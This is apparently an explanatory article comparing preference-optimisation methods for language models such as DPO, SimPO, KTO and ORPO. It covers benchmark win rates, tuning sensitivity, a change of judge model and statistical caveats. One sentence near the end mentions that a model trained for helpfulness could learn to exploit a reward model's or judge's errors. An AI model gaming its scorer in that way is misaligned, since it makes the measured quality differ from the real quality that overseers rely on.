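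Comparing two models directly and comparing each with a shared baseline can produce the same ranking but different gaps. Ahrabian and colleagues used a reward model to judge responses to HH-RLHF test prompts. The best SimPO model beat the dataset's chosen responses about 79.5% of the time, and the best DPO model about 77.1%. Against the SFT model's responses, the win rates were about 63.7% and 60.7%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each pair of win rates implies that SimPO should win slightly more than 53% of direct comparisons with DPO. It won 51.8% of those that had a winner.

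## What controlled comparisons of methods have found

Controlled comparisons vary only the training method and keep the starting SFT model, preference pairs and test prompts the same. They mostly find modest gaps between well-tuned methods. The ranking of methods often changes with their settings, the size of the model or the judge.

### The SimPO paper's results

In 2024, Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods on four starting models. For the two "Base" models, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraChat, a collection of example dialogues, and then trained them on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. The two "Instruct" models were chat models that Mistral and Meta had already released. Each generated five new responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and worst as the preference pair.

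The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with raw win rates in brackets.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.4% (6.2%) | 17.1% (14.7%) | 6.2% (4.6%) | 26.0% (25.3%) |
| DPO | 15.1% (12.5%) | 26.8% (24.9%) | 18.2% (15.5%) | 40.3% (37.9%) |
| IPO | 11.8% (9.4%) | 20.3% (20.3%) | 14.4% (14.2%) | 35.6% (35.6%) |
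| KTO | 13.1% (9.1%) | 24.5% (23.6%) | 14.2% (12.4%) | 33.1% (31.8%) |
| SimPO | 21.5% (20.8%) | 32.1% (34.8%) | 22.0% (20.3%) | 44.7% (40.5%) |

All four methods clearly beat the SFT model, except that KTO's raw lead on Mistral-Base is only 2.9 points. The gaps between the methods need more careful interpretation. The next table shows each of the other methods' raw win rates minus DPO's. Its last row gives rough unpaired margins of error. These are based on the standard errors of about one point that the paper reports for the Mistral models, and they assume a similar pattern for Llama.

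| Raw gap to DPO, in points | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | −3.1 | −4.6 | −1.3 | −2.3 |
| KTO | −3.4 | −1.3 | −3.1 | −6.1 |
| SimPO | +8.3 | +9.9 | +4.8 | +2.6 |
| 95% margin | ±3 | ±4 | ±3 | ±4 |

Eight of the twelve gaps exceed the margin, some of them barely. After a Bonferroni correction for twelve comparisons, four still do: SimPO's leads on the first three models and KTO's deficit on Llama-3-Instruct. Prompt-by-prompt results might confirm more of the gaps.

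Meng and colleagues remark that many variants of DPO showed no advantage over standard DPO, and their results support this. Excluding SimPO, the paper compares DPO with seven other methods on four models, giving 28 comparisons on length-controlled win rate. DPO scored lower in three of them, all against R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, and by at most 2.3 points.

Among the nine methods tested on Mistral-Instruct, DPO ranks third on AlpacaEval 2 but seventh on Arena-Hard. CPO, which drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT term to the loss, ranks first on Arena-Hard. CPO's responses to the AlpacaEval prompts were 80% longer than DPO's, and Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length.

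### How much depends on tuning

Meng and colleagues tried 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO but three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and searched four learning rates for each method. If all settings were equally good, the extra attempts would account for only about half a point of SimPO's eight-point lead over DPO.

A bigger risk is that a short list of settings leaves out the good ones. When Qu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO, its length-controlled win rate was 19.2% with $\beta$ at 0.01, 10.4% at 0.05 and 8.7% at 0.1. These are the three $\beta$ values tried for DPO in the SimPO paper. The best and worst win rates differ by 10.5 points, while SimPO's largest length-controlled lead over DPO was 6.4 points. DPO also did best at the lowest value in both lists, so a lower one might have improved it further.

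Qu and colleagues also repeated much of the SimPO comparison, with the same base model, the same two datasets and the same benchmark. Length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B were as follows:

| | Meng and colleagues, 2024 | Qu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 22.0% | 19.7% |
| DPO | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| R-DPO | 17.6% | 19.5% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 16.9% |
| SLiC-HF | 12.3% | 10.1% |
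| ORPO | 12.2% | 6.4% |
| CPO | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| SFT model | 6.2% | 6.8% |

The two rankings of the eight trained models have a correlation of 0.74, and the top three are the same in both. But SimPO's lead over DPO shrank from 3.8 points to 0.5, a gap well within what chance could produce, and IPO and ORPO each lost 5.8 points. On Qwen3-8B, which was not in the 2024 study, DPO scored slightly higher than SimPO (17.2% to 16.8%).

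One known difference between the two studies is the learning rate. Qu and colleagues (2026) used the same rate for every method, whereas the 2024 study searched for the best rate for each. A single rate makes the training conditions more uniform, but it can handicap methods that need a different one. Both studies are controlled comparisons, but the 2024 design tests how well each method can perform with tuning, while the 2026 design tests how the methods compare under one standard training setup.

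### Best settings and typical settings

Ahrabian and colleagues compared methods across a range of settings as well as at each method's best setting. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on a filtered part of the Safe RLHF data and tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF. The judge was an OpenAssistant reward model that scores each response separately. Besides DPO and SimPO, they tested their own LN-DPO, which divides DPO's log-ratios by response length.

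At their best settings, the three methods were nearly tied:

| Head-to-head, best settings | First method wins | Second method wins |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO against DPO | 51.1% | 47.5% |
| SimPO against LN-DPO | 51.1% | 46.4% |
| LN-DPO against DPO | 49.5% | 49.0% |

The best models differed more in response length. DPO's responses averaged 120 tokens, while LN-DPO's were 16% shorter and SimPO's were 23% shorter. LN-DPO and SimPO also stayed closer to the SFT model, with a KL divergence from it 21% to 26% lower than DPO's.

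Ahrabian and colleagues then compared each method at its 75th percentile, meaning a setting that did better than three-quarters of those tried. DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3%. Many DPO runs had barely improved on the SFT model, while SimPO and LN-DPO did well with a larger share of their settings. They conclude that SimPO and LN-DPO are safer choices for someone who can't run a large search over settings.

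That conclusion depends on which settings the search covered. DPO's largest $\beta$ was 50 times its smallest, while the ratio was only 2.5 for SimPO and 3.5 for LN-DPO. A wider range probably includes more bad values, so part of DPO's apparent fragility may come from the range tested. The researchers extended each range until results levelled off or became very erratic, which partly answers this objection. Someone who starts from a recommended value of $\beta$ faces less risk than the full range suggests.

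### Twenty variants of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (March 2026) covers more methods than either of these studies. Its author built OXRL, a training framework in which only the loss changes between methods. The author then used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 20 variants of DPO, running five seeds for each. The training pairs were the model's own answers to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The score was accuracy on 1,319 test problems, so the study used neither human raters nor a judge model.

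| | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Gap to DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

After correction for 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The paper concludes that changes to the loss function make a difference of about one point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

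The data don't show that the variants are equal. KTO scored close to DPO, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 points below DPO to 3.9 above. ORPO's interval runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points above DPO before the correction, so ORPO probably helps on this task. By the usual formula, five seeds give about a 20% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations without the correction and 2% with it, not the 80% the paper reports. For an 80% chance with the correction, a variant whose results varied as much as DPO's would have to differ from DPO by nearly 8 points.

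The framework also didn't pass the training seed to the component that shuffles the data, so supposedly different runs processed the same examples in the same order. According to the paper's appendix, 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses for all five seeds. Identical models that always pick the most likely token should get identical scores, yet the published table lists a spread for all 20 variants. The table gives DPO a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but according to the appendix, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with every seed listed. The paper doesn't reconcile these statements, so it is unclear what the spreads and p-values in the table measure.

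After fixing the fault, the author retrained five methods at this size with three seeds each. The new averages were close to the old ones: 49.1% for DPO, 52.2% for IPO, 51.2% for KTO and 38.7% for SimPO. The fault therefore probably did not distort those four averages much, but the author did not rerun ORPO, DPOP or the other 14 variants. In the reruns, every IPO model beat every DPO model. The paper's type of test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for that gap, which weakens the claim that no variant improves on DPO.

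SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. The paper reports using each method's published defaults, but it ran SimPO with $\beta$ at 0.1, while Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. At the paper's margin $\gamma$ of 0.5, a pair reaches the margin only when the chosen response's average probability per token is about 150 times the rejected one's, compared with about 1.3 times if $\beta$ were 2.0.

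With 7 billion parameters and the same settings, SimPO moved from last place to first, but this result depends on how the answers are scored. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible scoring searches the whole response for a number.

| Accuracy at 7B | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
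| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

SimPO leads DPO by two points under strict scoring, with an unpaired margin of error of ±2.7 points, but trails it by four under flexible scoring. The 7B models also used LoRA, which updates only a small number of added parameters, and the seed fault made the repeated runs identical. The ranking could plausibly change with model size, and a 1.5B result is poor evidence about a 7B model either way. But SimPO's first place comes from effectively one training run and one scoring rule.

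These results do not transfer directly to helpfulness. Even a large gap on GSM8K may not carry over to other mathematics, since five of the methods at 1.5B had accuracies within 0.54 points of each other on a harder mathematics test.

### When a new judge ranked the SFT model first

The 2024 SimPO paper used the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Qu and colleagues report that OpenAI has since retired this model, so nobody can score a new method on either benchmark under the same conditions.

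To see what a current judge would do, they took the Llama-3-Base models that the SimPO team had released and scored them on Arena-Hard v0.1 with GPT-4.1. The order changed drastically:

| Arena-Hard v0.1 | GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | GPT-4.1, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 3.3% | 26.4% | +23.1 |
| CPO | 5.8% | 22.4% | +16.6 |
| SimPO | 23.4% | 20.1% | −3.3 |
| DPO | 15.9% | 16.3% | +0.4 |
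| R-DPO | 17.2% | 14.5% | −2.7 |
| IPO | 17.8% | 13.4% | −4.4 |
| ORPO | 10.8% | 12.4% | +1.6 |
| KTO | 12.5% | 10.3% | −2.2 |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0% | 7.7% | +1.7 |

Taken at face value, the new scores mean that every form of preference optimisation made the model worse. Chance can't explain this, since the SFT model leads SimPO by 6.3 points with a margin of error of about 3. On Arena-Hard 2.0, the SFT model again came first, scoring 9.2% to DPO's 2.3% and SimPO's 1.8%.

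Two models account for most of the change. The other seven models' scores changed by less than five points and kept much of their order, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the two sets of scores. SimPO still leads DPO, but by 3.8 points instead of 7.5. A judge with different standards overall would probably have changed more of the scores.

GPT-4.1 may give higher scores to some feature that the SFT and CPO models' responses share. That feature is probably not length, because in the Mistral-Base results the SFT model's responses to the Arena-Hard prompts were among the shortest and the CPO model's were the longest. The SFT term in CPO's loss doesn't explain the pattern either, because ORPO and SLiC-HF also have one and their scores hardly changed.

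The responses may also have changed. In 2024, Meng and colleagues generated Arena-Hard responses by always picking the most likely token. Qu and colleagues don't state the temperature, length limit or chat template for the rescoring. If a wrong template or endless repetition spoiled the SFT model's responses in 2024, new settings could have fixed them. The error could instead be in the rescoring. The SFT model's 26.4% is close to the 22.3% that Llama-3-Instruct scored in 2024 before preference training, so someone may have loaded the wrong model.

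The scores alone can't separate the effect of changing the judge from the effect of regenerating the responses. Having GPT-4.1 judge the 2024 responses would separate them, if somebody has kept those responses. A score near 26% for the SFT model would suggest that the judge caused the difference, while a score near 3% would suggest that the generation settings or the model files did. Comparing 20 of the new SFT responses with the old ones would probably reveal a broken template within minutes.

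Qu and colleagues conclude that the old and new scores may not be comparable, and leave Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation. The caution is reasonable, and they still report the Arena-Hard results, but only in an appendix. Their main evaluation therefore relies on two benchmarks where preference optimisation looks good and omits the one where it looks harmful.

### Choosing the training pairs

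Methods can also differ in which pairs they train on. In online DPO, the model writes new responses during training and a judge labels them, so researchers must choose which pairs to label. Oh and colleagues compared random selection with active selection, which aims to pick the most informative pairs. Their active method first keeps the prompts for which the model's output is most uncertain, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, the log-ratio from the DPO formula.

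One study compared active selection with random selection on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using prompts from both halves of HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback. Labels came from three reward models and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on the harmlessness prompts, random selection had the higher win rate for every model.

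The researchers suggest that modern models produce responses varied and useful enough that a random sample contains most of the information worth learning. However, they tested only one kind of active selection.

The main benefit of active selection was stability, which win rates alone would not have shown. On the harmlessness prompts, with a safety reward model as the judge, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average score on seven standard benchmarks by 9.6 points. The standard deviation across seeds was 15.9 points because only some runs collapsed. Active selection left the average unchanged, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With DeBERTa, the weakest judge, win rates often exceeded 90% even when benchmark accuracy had fallen by more than ten points.

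Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, argue that the choice of pairs does matter when a model imitates one person's writing. Early in training, their rule favours pairs in which an outside evaluator scores the chosen response far above the rejected one. They report consistent gains in style and quality over standard versions of DPO. The two findings are compatible, because an evaluator's score contains information that the model's own uncertainty doesn't. But if the same evaluator is used to pick the training pairs and measure the result, the method has an advantage.

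### Evidence that methods do differ

The clearest differences between preference methods in these studies don't involve a judge at all. Meng and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K:

| GSM8K accuracy | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 28.1% | 40.5% | 46.3% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 21.8% | 40.3% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
| IPO | 27.1% | 39.4% | 22.7% | 58.2% |
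| KTO | 38.5% | 38.8% | 39.0% | 57.0% |
| ORPO | 42.2% | 36.9% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| SimPO | 22.2% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 50.7% |

ORPO beats DPO by 11 to 20 points on three of the four models, and the unpaired margin of error on each gap is at most ±4 points. Each score comes from one trained model, but differences between seeds would have to be several times larger than those in the OXRL study to explain these gaps. ORPO also had the highest average of the 20 variants in that study, which used a different model and different training data. Meng and colleagues suggest that the SFT term in ORPO's loss may protect skills that preference training otherwise erodes, but they also mention that mismatched chat templates could have lowered some scores.

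On Llama-3-Instruct, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 26% to 40% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 69% to 50%. ORPO raised the win rate by only 2.5 points and lowered the mathematics score by 4 points. A ranking by win rate alone places DPO far ahead and omits its larger drop in mathematics.

Removing the division by response length from SimPO's loss function lowered its length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% on Mistral-Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues found that the altered models wrote long, repetitive text, which anyone can confirm by reading the responses. Changing the loss function can therefore make a model much worse, even if few changes improve much on DPO.

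There is also good evidence that training on responses the model generates as it learns can matter more than the choice of DPO variant. In the OXRL study, an online reinforcement learning method averaged 58.0% on GSM8K with a 1.5B-parameter model, compared with 49.1% for DPO after the seed fix, and the ranges of the three runs didn't overlap. Arithmetic suits this approach because a program can check every answer. Training for helpfulness this way would require a reward model or a judge, and the model being trained could learn to exploit the scorer's errors.

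### Reading one close result

When Ahrabian and colleagues compared SimPO and DPO head to head, SimPO won 51.8% of the comparisons that had a winner. This margin is typical of the close results in papers on preference optimisation.

It takes about 2,900 decided comparisons to shrink the 95% margin of error to 1.8 points, the size of SimPO's lead. With all 8,500 or so test prompts in HH-RLHF, the margin would be ±1.1 points and the lead would be significant. But the prompts aren't independent, since a small group of workers wrote most of them. If 20 workers had each written 425 prompts, a correlation of only 0.005 between results on the same worker's prompts would widen the margin to ±1.9 points, slightly more than the lead.

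Tuning could account for part of SimPO's lead, because the comparison uses the best model from each search and SimPO's search covered more settings. If all settings were equally good, the larger search would add about 0.3 points to its lead with 8,500 prompts.

The result also comes from comparing one trained model per method, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs. If retraining both models with new seeds typically moved the head-to-head win rate by one point, training variation alone would give a margin of error of ±2 points, and using more prompts would not reduce it.

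The judge adds more uncertainty than any of these. It is a reward model that scores each response separately, so position bias can't occur. If it correctly identified real wins equally often for both methods and had a Youden's J of 0.4, people would prefer SimPO in about 54.6% of comparisons, and the judge's figure of 51.8% would understate SimPO's lead. But if people had no preference between the two models, the judge could still produce 51.8% by correctly identifying 71.8% of SimPO's real wins and 68.2% of DPO's. Nobody has checked its error rates on these responses.

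The researchers cut off all responses at 256 tokens, which may have caused unequal errors. DPO's responses were longer on average, so more of them probably stopped mid-sentence, and the reward model may have given them lower scores as a result.

SimPO's slightly higher win rates against the chosen responses and the SFT model add little evidence, because all three comparisons use the same two models and the same judge. The single score also doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness. SimPO could have gained its lead by refusing more often, explaining more clearly or stopping before the limit.

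The result is good evidence that the two best models were close by this reward model's standard, but weak evidence that SimPO is the better method. Human raters would have to make about 5,900 comparisons, excluding ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 51.8%. A developer who has to choose sooner could reasonably pick SimPO because its responses are shorter and it needs no reference model, which cut training time by about a fifth in tests by Meng and colleagues.
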